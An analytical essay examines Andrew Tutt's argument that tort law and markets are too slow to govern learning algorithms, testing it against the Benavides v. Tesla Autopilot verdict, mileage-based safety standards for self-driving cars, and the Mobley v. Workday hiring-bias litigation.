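# Andrew Tutt's case against relying on tort law and markets to govern complex algorithms

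## Why Tutt thinks courts and markets will respond too slowly

*An FDA for Algorithms*, published in the *Administrative Law Review* in 2017, set out the American lawyer Andrew Tutt's argument that the most dangerous computer algorithms should need a federal agency's approval before anyone may sell or distribute them. His model was the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US agency that decides whether a new medicine may go on sale. Under this kind of rule, usually called pre-market approval, a product stays off the market until an agency has found it safe and effective for its intended use. Tutt had circulated a draft in March 2016. When the article came out, he was an attorney-adviser in the Office of Legal Counsel at the US Department of Justice, and he noted on the first page that the views were his own. He now argues appeals at the law firm Arnold & Porter.

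Most of the article is about the agency and its powers, but the case for having one depends on Tutt's claim that the ordinary ways of controlling dangerous products would not work well enough for these algorithms. Of these, he mainly considers tort law, which lets people sue whoever harmed them for compensation, and reputation, since firms lose customers when their products hurt people. He discusses both in only a few pages and makes his central claim in a single paragraph.

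### How lawsuits and lost sales deter harm

Lawyers call tort law ex post liability because it operates after an accident, whereas ex ante regulation consists of rules, tests or approvals that apply before any harm occurs. But liability can also influence what firms do beforehand, because a firm that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. The legal economist Steven Shavell gives the standard account in *Liability for Accidents* (2005). Suppose a firm spends an amount x on care, and an accident that does harm h has probability p(x), which falls as x rises. The best level of care for society minimises the total cost, x + p(x)h. A firm that has to pay h every time it causes an accident bears that total, so it chooses the same level.

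Under strict liability, a firm must pay for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Under negligence, the more common rule, the injured person must prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Shavell shows that negligence can produce the same level of care as strict liability if the court sets its standard correctly, because a firm must pay for all the harm unless it meets that standard. In Shavell's model, a court applying strict liability needs to observe only the harm, while a court applying negligence must also determine how much care was reasonable and how much the defendant took. American courts mostly use negligence and keep strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as the use of explosives.

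Product liability, another branch of tort law, makes manufacturers and sellers pay for harm from defective products. The defect may be in the manufacture or design, or it may be a missing warning. Causation and foreseeability also limit liability throughout tort law. The person suing must normally prove that the defendant's conduct or product caused the harm. In Shavell's example, a surgeon who botches an operation is not liable if the patient would have died during it anyway. Foreseeability limits liability to the kinds of harm that a reasonable person could have expected.

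Reputation can work faster than any of this. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) give examples in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*. The painkiller Tylenol's market share fell from 35% to 5% after seven people died from contaminated capsules in 1982. Odwalla, a juice company, lost 90% of its sales in 1996 when bacteria in its products killed one person and made some sixty others ill. Audi's American car sales fell by 69% after reports of sudden acceleration, but a US study later attributed the problem to driver error, so buyers may have been wrong to blame the cars.

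The same authors explain that this pressure fails when consumers don't notice harms, which is more likely if the losses are small or rare, hard to trace to a product, delayed by years, or concealed. Shavell's survey illustrates this with a simple model. If buyers can see how risky each firm's product is, the market alone leads firms to take the right amount of care. If buyers know only the average risk across all firms, no firm can charge more for being safer, and without liability none of them spends anything on safety. Much therefore depends on whether outsiders can find out what a product does and why it went wrong, which is where Tutt's doubts about algorithms begin.

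### Programs that are hard to predict and to explain

Tutt's concern is limited to learning algorithms, whose behaviour comes from training on data. Conventional programs don't worry him, because a person writes out every step and the programmer can find and correct the mistake when something fails. He also considers most learning algorithms harmless, since nobody is in danger when a program wrongly guesses which film or brand of soap a customer will like.

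Tutt illustrates the difference with two chess programs. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, judged positions by more than 8,000 features, most of which its programmers had chosen and weighted by hand. Giraffe, from 2015, extracted its own features by playing against itself. By Tutt's account, after 72 hours of training it could play about as well as programs that experts had spent decades tuning. Because nobody had told Giraffe what makes a position good, people couldn't simply look up the criteria it used.

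From this Tutt concludes that it is hard to predict what an algorithm will do and hard to explain afterwards why it did it. He calls these the problems of predictability and explainability. One of his examples is IBM's Watson, which answered "Toronto" to a clue in the category "U.S. Cities" on its way to winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Its engineers had several theories, including that the program may have given the category too little weight or that it might have mattered that some American towns are also called Toronto. They could not settle on one, and they had no ready way to teach Watson not to repeat the error. Tutt finds the same uncertainty in a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot.

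Tutt admits that people are unpredictable too, but human beings evolved to understand one another, not software. Developers often make software even harder to understand by keeping their methods as trade secrets. As a result, the developer knows much more about the product than the buyer, the victim or the court does, which economists call an information asymmetry.

Tutt thinks programmers can sometimes reduce this opacity by discovering which hidden features make a black-box program effective and then building a more transparent one that performs as well. He suggests that a federal standard could push them to do so. This slightly weakens his case against relying on courts. If explainability is partly a design choice, a court could also encourage it by holding an inexplicable failure against the company that chose to build the system that way, a possibility Tutt does not consider.

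### Measuring, tracing and assigning responsibility

Tutt expects three difficulties when such an algorithm hurts someone. The first is measuring how far the algorithm was responsible. Algorithms will make decisions that no human would have made, in situations that no human has faced. A self-driving car might deliberately cause one accident to avoid a worse one. A trading program might buy a security on what would be, in a person, a good-faith belief that the price would rise. Tutt writes that courts have a workable idea of what negligence means for a person, but nobody has an equally clear idea of what it means for an algorithm. It may even be unclear whether the algorithm's behaviour was a bug or a feature.

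This is a difficulty for negligence if the question is whether the *algorithm* behaved culpably, as Tutt frames it. A court could instead ask whether the company tested the system adequately or ignored warning signs, and courts routinely answer such questions about human conduct. Under strict liability, the court would not need to ask about carelessness.

Tutt next turns to tracing. He argues that even with a perfectly clear legal standard, it could be extremely hard to know whether an algorithm met it on a particular occasion. If the trading program's bet loses money, the program may have picked up a genuine pattern in its training data (the "signal") and been unlucky, since even a sound forecast sometimes fails. Or it may have picked up a meaningless pattern (the "noise") and been wrong from the start. The loss alone doesn't show which happened. Tutt sees the same problem in a hiring program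 that turns away members of one group.

Much of what Tutt calls tracing is the problem of fault again, which is somewhat different from the causation that a claimant has to prove in court. In the trading example, nobody doubts that the program placed the order or that the order lost the money. It is unclear why the program placed it, and that bears on whether the program was defective. Causation in the strict sense is hardest to prove when the victim cannot tell whether an algorithm had anything to do with the harm.

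Last, someone has to decide which people should pay. Tutt observes that firms can split up algorithms in ways that are impossible with many other products, and he describes three businesses. One sells or gives away code, which others copy, modify and use in ways its author never imagined. Another sells only the data on which customers train their own algorithms, and how well the data works depends on what each customer does with it. A third sells a complete service in which a person has the final say, such as a trading system that needs human confirmation for every trade. Tutt thinks it will be hard to divide liability in each case, but he does not say it will be impossible. He cites several articles on tort liability for robots and driverless cars without working through their proposed answers.

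### Where "too slow" comes from

Tutt bases his positive case for an agency on three properties of algorithms: their complexity, opacity and dangerousness. He adapted these reasons from a proposal about banking. After the 2008 financial crisis, Posner and Weyl (2013), in *An FDA for Financial Innovation*, called for a ban on selling new financial products until an agency had approved them. They acknowledged in their 2012 working paper that approval before sale is uncommon outside medicine, so they had to explain why finance should require it. They argued that finance resembles medicine in three respects.

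Posner and Weyl pointed to the need for expertise. A person shopping for a television knows her own tastes better than any expert could, but she does not know which drug will cure her or which investments suit her age and income. Tutt's "complexity" extends this concern to algorithms, whose benefits and harms are hard to quantify without specialist knowledge. Posner and Weyl also pointed to the extent of the danger, because a wrong choice of medicine can in rare cases be devastating, and a financial failure can damage a whole society. Tutt's "dangerousness" extends this concern to programs that run a power grid, assist in surgery or drive a car.

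People usually learn from bad purchases, but for some products the feedback is delayed and uncertain. An ineffective drug may go undetected for years, and an unsound investment can look healthy until a once-in-a-lifetime crisis. Weyl and Posner concluded that advance regulation suits such cases better than tort remedies, because victims find out about the harm too late. Tutt recast this problem as "opacity". He writes that algorithms may do "small but severe long-term harms", or make grievous errors with low probability. His central claim is that although tort law and reputation together correct accidents at an acceptable pace for many other products, with algorithms "the market and tort regulatory system are likely to prove too slow".

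Tutt borrows this argument from Posner and Weyl but changes it. They described victims who do not know in time that something has hurt them. Tutt keeps that problem but puts another before it, the difficulty of tracing responsibility and attaching it to a human being. This second problem affects victims who know they are hurt but cannot prove who should pay, and faster courts would not help them. "Too slow" therefore covers two complaints, and the one about proof is probably the more serious.

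The claim is also stronger for the harms Tutt calls "small but severe" than for rare and grievous errors. The phrase is odd, but he presumably means harms that are slight in each instance and add up over the years. These fit almost exactly the conditions under which Polinsky and Shavell expect sales to hold up despite injuries, and an individual victim may have too little at stake to sue. A firm may go for years without a rare and grievous error, so buyers can learn little from its record in advance, but once a disaster happens and people know the source, they can react very quickly, as the makers of Tylenol found. Polinsky and Shavell think market pressure is strongest for widely sold products, because journalists and regulators watch them, and a popular algorithm from a large company seems to be such a product.

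Polinsky and Shavell themselves identify a gap in that reply. Market pressure protects a firm's customers but does little for strangers, such as homeowners living beside a chemical factory that explodes, because they were never going to buy from the firm. A pedestrian hit by a self-driving car is in the same position. Polinsky and Shavell consider the case for liability stronger for strangers than for customers. If liability fails to protect strangers, they have little other protection.

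### When a firm skips a precaution worth taking

Tutt also argues that enforcement by courts after the event would be "too blunt" to keep unsafe algorithms off the market. He says developers can prevent many harms at the design stage by testing extensively and by choosing kinds of algorithm that people can predict and explain. That is true, but it does not yet count against tort law, because on Shavell's account the prospect of paying damages is what makes a firm test its product at that stage. The objection works only if that prospect is too weak. A calculation shows how it might be, using illustrative numbers that do not come from Tutt.

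Suppose a company is about to release a system that has a 1% risk of causing $10 million of harm, and a $40,000 precaution would remove the risk. If the company is certain to pay for any harm, its expected liability is 1% of $10 million, or $100,000, so it spends the $40,000. Now suppose a victim would have only a 30% chance of proving the case. The company's expected liability falls to $30,000, which is less than the precaution costs, so it skips the precaution even though taking it would prevent $100,000 of expected harm.

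In the example, the company takes the precaution only if the chance of proof is above 40%. It would have skipped the precaution even if the court could rule the morning after the accident. Shavell had modeled this kind of weakened incentive in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), where liability falls short because injurers may escape suit or be unable to pay in full.

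Concern for its reputation could restore the company's incentive to choose safety. If it also expected to lose more than $1 million in profits after an accident, its expected costs would rise by over $10,000, enough to make safety worthwhile again. But a victim may be unable to prove the case because nobody can tell what went wrong, and then customers cannot tell either. Liability and reputation are therefore prone to fail together, which is perhaps the best argument for Tutt's position, although he does not make it explicitly.

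A court could also restore the company's original incentive by awarding more in the cases that victims can prove. With a 30% chance of proof, damages would have to be about $33 million, and the company would have to be able to pay them. An agency could require the $40,000 precaution only if it knew about both the precaution and the 1% risk. In Shavell's model, regulation also falls short because the regulator lacks knowledge of the risk, and Shavell concludes that using liability and regulation together is generally better than relying on either alone.

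### State courts, fifty standards and the automobile

Tort law in the United States is mostly state law, so Tutt's doubts about it overlap with his doubts about letting states regulate algorithms. He concedes that tort law has dealt "effectively, if imperfectly" with transformational technologies in the past. His leading example is the automobile, to which judges adapted common-law principles that were developed before it existed. He also grants that states can serve as laboratories for new legal rules, and that federal agencies have a reputation for tunnel vision and for focusing on whichever risk is in the news.

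Tutt calls the case for state regulation weak. Judges are generalists, and he expects their efforts to keep up with a rapidly changing technology to be "fitful, imperfect, and slow". State legislatures are as vulnerable as federal agencies to capture by the industries they oversee, and sometimes more so. The same program may also run in cars, planes and online services across the country, so state-by-state rules would produce a patchwork of safety standards. Tutt thinks developers would rather meet a single national standard than fifty different ones.

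The last point concerns uniformity rather than speed. Fifty standards are a nuisance for developers and may hold back innovation, as Tutt says, but it does not follow that victims would go uncompensated or that firms would take less care. The remark about generalist judges does concern speed, but Tutt concedes that judges adapted to the automobile, so he needs to explain why they would not adapt as well to algorithms. He does not compare how long the earlier adaptation took with how long this one might take. His explanation has to come from opacity. A mechanic can take apart a failed brake to find the fault, but with a learning algorithm there may be nothing comparable to find. That is plausible, but it means his forecast about courts depends on his premise that these algorithms are hard to explain.

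### What Tutt leaves undeveloped

*An FDA for Algorithms* predicts that tort law will fail but contains very little tort doctrine. Tutt does not examine how courts decide causation, or whether they might ease the burden of proof when the defendant holds all the evidence. He also says little about foreseeability, although his premise that learning algorithms are unpredictable almost by definition raises the issue. A developer might argue that no reasonable person could have expected the harm. A victim could answer that a failure of that general kind was predictable, even if the particular one was not.

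Tutt's most important omission is strict liability. It would remove much of the difficulty of judging carelessness in cases involving algorithms, because carelessness would no longer matter. Courts would still have to decide how to divide damages between the programmer and the seller of the data, and strict liability would not help victims who never discover that an algorithm was involved. But by leaving it out, Tutt leaves open whether tort law as a whole must fail or only negligence would struggle.

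Tutt also offers no evidence of lawsuits that failed, and he presents his claim as a forecast. Some evidence about other products supports him. Polinsky and Shavell report that product liability had led to no measurable gain in safety for the several widely sold products that researchers had studied. However, they attribute this largely to market forces and regulation having already improved safety, whereas Tutt expects market forces to be weak.

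Tutt does not propose to abolish tort law. He wants his proposed agency to develop standards for distributing liability among "coders, implementers, distributors, and end-users", with attention to both compensation for victims and innovation. Those standards would help courts assign responsibility, which he thinks they would do badly alone. He also expects developers to welcome preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, including state tort claims. He does not settle how far people could still sue over an algorithm the agency had approved.

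## A self-driving car crash: can a court find fault in a learning system?

Tutt's examples of failures that nobody could explain include a crash near Williston, Florida, in May 2016. A Tesla Model S was running on Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that steers and controls speed but needs a person to supervise it, when a tractor-trailer turned left across its path. The car did not brake, and its driver died. Tutt lists the explanations Tesla and others had offered. The radar and camera may have missed the trailer, or the software may not have distinguished its white side from a bright sky. The system may have taken the trailer for an overpass or an overhead sign and ignored it, or it may have recognised the danger but been unable to stop in time.

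The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major transport accidents but cannot make rules, published its findings in 2017. It attributed the crash to the truck driver, who failed to give way, and to the Tesla driver, who had stopped watching the road because he relied too much on the automation. It also criticised Tesla for a design that let him go for long periods without watching the road. The board found that Tesla had not designed the software to identify a truck crossing the car's path.

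The board did not have to choose among Tutt's explanations. If a company sells a system that cannot handle crossing traffic and lets drivers behave as though it can, an investigator can criticise the product without knowing how the system interpreted the camera's image of the trailer. A court can likewise examine the company's design, warnings and marketing without first defining negligence for an algorithm, as a jury in Miami did in 2025.

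### Benavides v. Tesla

On the night of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He was pressing the accelerator, which took the car to 62 mph although Autopilot's cruise control was limited to 45 on that road. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing nearby. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured. According to the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025), the car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it neither sounded a warning nor applied the emergency brakes.

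Benavides's family and Angulo sued Tesla for defective design, failure to warn, defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation. The claims about design and warnings reached the jury. Florida treats these claims as strict product liability, so the plaintiffs had to prove that the car was defective and that the defect was a substantial cause of the harm, but not that Tesla was careless. A design is defective in Florida if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in foreseeable use. Plaintiffs can also prove a defect by showing that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. A court can apply either test without a theory of how an algorithm can be negligent.

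The plaintiffs' experts identified three faults in the design:

- Drivers could use Autopilot on unsuitable roads. The owner's manual said that its steering function was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the software let McGee turn it on anyway. The plaintiffs said General Motors already blocked its own system, Super Cruise, outside the roads it was designed for.
- Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive. In three months, it had shut McGee out 23 times for inattention. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and carried on with Autopilot running again.
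- The car failed to warn him or brake for obstacles it had detected.

The third fault raised the difficulty Tutt predicted. Mary Cummings, one of the plaintiffs' experts, could not tell whether Autopilot had suppressed the emergency brakes or the brakes had failed independently. The plaintiffs' lawyers called the relationship between the systems "opaque" and blamed the complex algorithms that ran them. But the complaints about roads and attention did not depend on the answer, and Judge Beth Bloom let the case go to trial. The plaintiffs would have had a much harder time if they had been able to complain only about the braking.

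Tesla had also released a video stating that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, had said in 2016 that cars on Autopilot were already safer than human drivers. There was no evidence that McGee saw the video, and he said Musk's claims had not affected his decision to buy. Bloom still considered Tesla's public statements relevant to whether the danger of relying on Autopilot would be obvious to an ordinary buyer.

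Tesla argued that McGee alone caused the crash. In its motion after the trial, Tesla (2025) said that he had overridden the car's safety features by keeping his foot on the accelerator, and that no car in the world in 2019 could have prevented the collision. To support the second claim, an expert for the company had tested a Mercedes, a Subaru and a Volvo. Bloom excluded the expert's daytime tests at 25 mph because they were too unlike the crash, but admitted tests at night and at about the speed of McGee's car.

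Causation was probably the weakest part of the plaintiffs' case. Their experts conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone even without Autopilot, and that people in ordinary cars also run that stop sign. Bloom ruled that the plaintiffs did not have to exclude this possibility with certainty, and that a jury could find that Autopilot's design had more likely than not contributed to the crash. The question is difficult, but it concerns a distracted driver rather than a learning algorithm, and juries have long decided such questions.

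### How the plaintiffs got the data

Shortly after the crash, the car's computer sent Tesla a "snapshot", data that the company can turn into a video of what the car detected and did. The plaintiffs began asking for the data in May 2023, and Tesla told them it could not find the snapshot. In August 2024 they obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol. According to the same court's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), their experts then recovered the whole snapshot and discovered that Tesla had received it. A *Washington Post* report quoted in FlowingData's *Hacker accesses crash data against Tesla in $243m ruling* describes how a hacker known as greentheonly found the key data within minutes.

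Bloom found that Tesla had negligently failed to locate the data but had not wilfully withheld it, and she ordered the company to pay the plaintiffs' related legal and expert costs. Electrek (2025), a news site about electric vehicles, went further and accused Tesla of years of deception. In a separate Tesla case, a Florida state judge found in October 2025 that the company had deliberately disregarded two orders from 2023 to hand over evidence, according to CleanTechnica (2025).

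Much of the difficulty in Benavides arose because Tesla had records that the victims lacked, a more mundane problem than the opacity that worries Tutt. Courts can correct this by ordering disclosure, but here getting the records took more than a year and someone with unusual skills. A rule that made carmakers keep crash data and hand it over promptly would have helped the plaintiffs a great deal, without requiring anyone to approve the software before sale.

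### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and set compensation for the victims at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing the company's total to about $243 million. Tesla had earlier refused to settle for $60 million (Fortune, 2025).

Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, concluding that the trial evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, and the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla in July. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that they asked the court to overturn the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation.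 That limit would be about $128 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby, also filed a brief, opposing any legal duty to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. The appeal was still pending in August 2026.

If the appeals court only reduces the punitive damages, the finding of a defect will stand. But a ruling that no reasonable jury could have found Autopilot defective would make the case look much more like the failure of tort law that Tutt predicted.

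### Six years to a verdict

The verdict came more than six years after the crash and four years after the first lawsuit. This supports Tutt's claim that courts are slow, particularly when a company can change its software every few weeks. The prospect of damages can still influence a company long before a verdict, as Shavell's account of liability requires, but in 2019 Tesla had little reason to expect a loss on this scale. No plaintiff had won a trial against it over a fatal Autopilot crash. In the first such trial, the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared the company, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. Tesla had settled many similar cases, and courts had dismissed others.

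The cost of proof also supports Tutt's case. The plaintiffs needed an accident reconstruction specialist, an expert on autonomous systems and someone who could extract deleted data. Lawyers will pay for that when the claim involves a death and tens of millions of dollars, but probably not for a broken wrist. The evidence can also disappear. Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025) reported that, after the verdict, the lawyer Mike Nelson advised Tesla owners to ask their insurers to keep a wrecked car until someone had worked out what happened.

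But federal agencies did not prevent this crash either, despite plenty of warning. After the 2016 accident, and well over a year before McGee's crash, the NTSB recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers restrict automation to the conditions it was designed for and monitor drivers more effectively. Both measures address faults that the plaintiffs later alleged. Tesla did not respond. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, later concluded that Autopilot did not do enough to keep drivers attentive. Tesla then agreed to a recall, but the district court noted that the company still did not restrict Autopilot to suitable roads. Tutt could fairly reply that neither agency had the power he wants, to keep a system off the market until its maker had fixed such problems.

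### Paying without proof of a defect

The plaintiffs in Benavides could point to a poorly supervised driver and to a company that had oversold its product. A fully driverless car has no driver to mislead. If it swerves into a cyclist and nobody can find out why, a plaintiff may have no better warning or alternative design to point to, and Tutt's worry about explanation becomes much more serious.

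Georgetown law professor David Vladeck, whose *Machines Without Principals* (2014) Tutt cites, thought that existing product liability law could deal with most accidents involving autonomous cars, because people would usually be able to trace them to a fault in design, manufacture or warnings. For accidents that nobody can explain, he proposed strict liability, with no need to prove fault or a defect. The companies that built the car would pay and could spread the cost through its price. He argued that this would compensate innocent people and avoid expensive litigation over unanswerable questions. He also suggested treating these companies as a common enterprise, so that the victim would not have to work out which one was responsible.

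This is a strong reply to Tutt because it makes the algorithm's reasoning irrelevant to whether the victim gets paid. It would also go further than the strict product liability in Benavides, where the plaintiffs still had to prove a defect. A court would still need to decide whether the driverless car or another driver caused the crash. Vladeck's rule also fits awkwardly with a system like Autopilot, where a human is supposed to be in charge. And the rule would do nothing to stop the first accident if the company misjudged the risk or could not afford to pay.

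### How many miles would prove a car safe?

Approval before release is meant to prevent the first accident, but an agency would need evidence that the car is safe. Tutt offers a sample standard based on American roads in 2012. A self-driving car must be shown, with 95% confidence, to be involved in fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles.

Suppose a car has fatal accidents at random, at an average rate of r per mile. Its chance of driving m miles without one is e^(−rm). For an agency to be 95% confident that the true rate is below Tutt's limit, the car must complete a test without a fatal accident, and the test must be long enough that a car exactly at the limit would have only a 5% chance of doing so. That requires rm to be about 3.0. At Tutt's limit of 1.13 per 100 million miles, m is about 265 million miles. A hundred cars averaging 25 mph day and night would need about 12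 years to drive that far.

This assumes no fatal accidents. A single one would raise the requirement to about 420 million miles. Even a car twice as safe as the standard would have only a 22% chance of driving 265 million miles without a fatal accident, so the test would often hold back cars that meet the standard. After each major software update, it would also be unclear whether the old miles still count.

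Tutt's companion standard of fewer than 80 injuries per 100 million miles is far more practical. A car with half that injury rate could pass after about 15 million miles and six injuries. But a good injury record is only indirect evidence about deaths, because a system might avoid many minor collisions and still fail badly in a rare situation.

Simulation could reduce the need for road testing. Engineers can replay dangerous moments thousands of times, vary the speed or the light, and check that an update has not brought back an old fault. But they can't reliably estimate the death rate this way unless the simulation contains the right hazards in the right proportions, and unexpected hazards are the hardest to include. The simulation would also have to predict how people behave around the car, which for Autopilot would have included owners like McGee.

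Staged release deals with this better, because a company can start with a few cars on easy roads, use human safety drivers and expand as results come in. Tutt suggests something similar, that an agency could approve a self-driving algorithm for cruise control on condition that people use it only on highways. If the agency had also made Tesla enforce such a condition in its software, Autopilot would not have been available on McGee's road, and justifying that restriction would not have required 265 million miles of testing. But staged release cannot establish a very low death rate before the public faces any risk, because it gathers evidence by exposing some of the public to the cars.

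Driverless taxis have developed in roughly this way. Waymo, the largest American operator, had published results covering 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025. It reported about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than it would expect from human drivers in the same areas. That is good evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers where they operate, but 127 million miles is less than half the distance Tutt's standard would require even if there were no fatal accidents.

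In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in one of the other vehicles. Tutt's standard would count this crash against Waymo because it covers every fatal accident in which the car is "involved", whoever is to blame. An agency could exclude such cases, but it would then have to decide who was at fault, just as a court does.

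## Hiring software and chatbots: tracing harm and dividing responsibility

A person rejected by a hiring program may not even know that a program was involved, let alone whether it treated other people better, whereas everyone involved in a car crash knows that something has gone wrong. If a hiring program rejects too many applicants of one race or sex, Tutt writes, the cause could be a flaw in the design of the training algorithm, a programmer's typing error, a problem with the training data, or society-wide discrimination that the program picked up. There might also be no discrimination, just an improbable run of results. Tutt thinks that tracing the outcome to a problem with the algorithm could be "nearly impossible".

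### Liability for unequal results

He may well be right, but American courts can often decide a discrimination case without finding the source. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, an employer can be liable for disparate impact, which occurs when a hiring practice that looks neutral disproportionately excludes one group, even if nobody intended it to. This liability comes from statute, not tort law, and has its own rules of proof. Rejected applicants must identify the practice and show that it caused a significant disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business.

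Applicants normally have to identify which part of the hiring process caused the harm. But if they can show that its elements cannot be separated for analysis, the statute lets a court treat the whole process as one practice. A court could therefore hold an employer liable for an opaque program's results without learning whether the data or a typing error caused them.

A common first check is the four-fifths rule, which comes from guidelines that federal agencies adopted in 1978. Suppose a program passes 60% of the men who apply and 42% of the women. The ratio of the two rates is 0.70, which is below 0.80, so under the guidelines the program would generally count as having an adverse impact on women. The ratio alone does not rule out chance. If 50 men and 50 women applied, a gap at least that large would occur about 9% of the time even if the program treated the sexes alike. With 500 of each,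 the probability falls below one in a million.

Tutt includes this rule in his table of sample standards for the agency he proposes. The group of applicants that a hiring program favours must not, with 95% confidence, underrepresent any protected class by more than 20%. An agency applying that standard would measure results, much as a court does under existing law, so in this example, at least, neither would need to trace the harm to the typing error.

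The remedies are weaker than in tort, however. Applicants who win a disparate-impact case under Title VII can get back pay and an order to stop the practice, but Congress allows punitive damages and compensation for distress only for intentional discrimination. Companies therefore have less reason to pay for bias tests.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. From 2017 he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that handled applications through Workday, a large supplier of personnel software, and by his account, all of them rejected him. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), he said that one job had the same requirements as contract work he was already doing for Hewlett Packard, and that he applied for another at 12:55 a.m.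 and was rejected at 1:50 a.m. In February 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

Workday replied that the discrimination statutes did not cover software vendors. But the statutes define an employer to include "any agent" of an employer, and in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday could be liable as an agent if its customers had delegated to it the traditional job of rejecting or advancing applicants. She contrasted this with an employer using a spreadsheet to filter out everyone over 40, where the spreadsheet's maker has no part in the decision. She dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination because he had not alleged facts suggesting that Workday intended its tools to discriminate.

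Lin was worried about a gap in liability. At the hearing, she had asked about a vendor that knowingly sells employers a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, without telling them that it does so. The employers would not be liable for intentional discrimination because they did not know, so if the vendor was not liable either, nobody would be. Her ruling partly answers Tutt's worry about dividing responsibility between a company that sells an algorithmic service and the people who act on its output. It would be harder to apply to his other examples, such as a firm that sells only training data, which has probably not taken over anybody's hiring.

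Lin thought the number and timing of the rejections, together with Mobley's allegations about biased training data, made it plausible that the software had caused them. That was enough for Mobley to start a lawsuit, though he would need much more to win.

In May 2025 Lin let the age claim go forward provisionally for a much larger group. Her *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 and over who had applied through Workday since September 2020 and whom its AI had assessed but not recommended. Workday said that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in that period. Lin reasoned that statistics could show whether the system put older applicants as a group at a disadvantage, even if the effect varied between employers, so the question could be answered for everyone at once. For the time being, the order only let the plaintiffs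 notify other applicants, and Workday could challenge the group again once both sides had gathered evidence.

Workday first tried to end the age claim by arguing in January 2026 that the age discrimination statute gives job applicants no disparate-impact claim, the trade publication HR Dive reported. Two federal appeals courts share that view, but the claim survived. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, Bussing judged that the resulting order in March had changed very little.

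On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify the case as a class action, citing testimony that people had submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 (BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). Workday opposed the request on 10 November and asked her to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says there is no evidence that its AI assessed most of these people. It also says that two different companies built the three features in dispute and trained them on different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation.

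Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. This comparison is weaker than it looks because people join a lawsuit like this after employers have rejected them, so rejections from both groups are unsurprising. A better test would compare how older applicants fared relative to younger ones at each kind of employer. If the gap were no wider where the features were on, the software would probably not be to blame. The missing ages are a more serious problem for the plaintiffs, although Lin has suggested estimating them from graduation years.

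She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. After nearly four years, no court has decided whether the software discriminates.

### Who would have noticed?

Mobley could suspect a pattern only because he had applied so often through the same vendor. Most applicants see a handful of rejections, and an employer sees its own applicants but not those of Workday's roughly 11,500 other customers. Workday hosts the data for all of them, but it told the court that its contracts barred it from examining applicants' personal information. The contracts make an exception for a court order, so the lawsuit itself may make a proper comparison possible.

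Reputation would do little here because Workday's customers are employers, and an employer whose software wrongly rejects a good 55-year-old candidate will usually hire somebody else and never find out. The applicants are not customers, and neither are the homeowners beside the chemical factory in Polinsky and Shavell's example.

Applicants can't count on the federal government to investigate, either. On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), where Tutt worked when his article came out, concluded that the guidelines containing the four-fifths rule adopt an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the statute, plans to rescind its interpretive part of the guidelines, with a projected date of November 2026, according to National Law Review. In July the commission also proposed ending employers' reports on the demographic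 make-up of their workforces, according to Foley & Lardner's *EEOC Moves Forward with Proposal to End EEO-1 Reporting*. Applicants can still sue because the opinion lacks the force of law, as Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) explains.

This complicates Tutt's argument for a federal agency, because his sample standard for hiring software comes from the guidelines that the government now wants to abandon. An agency with the powers he proposes could have demanded a comparison of older and younger applicants before Workday sold anything, which would have been far better than waiting for Mobley to sue. But a private lawsuit can continue when officials lose interest, although it depends on the plaintiffs' lawyers. A week before a deadline in January 2026, Mobley's lawyers asked for six more months, blaming late disclosure by Workday. Lin questioned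 whether they could adequately represent so many people without changing their approach or bringing in help.

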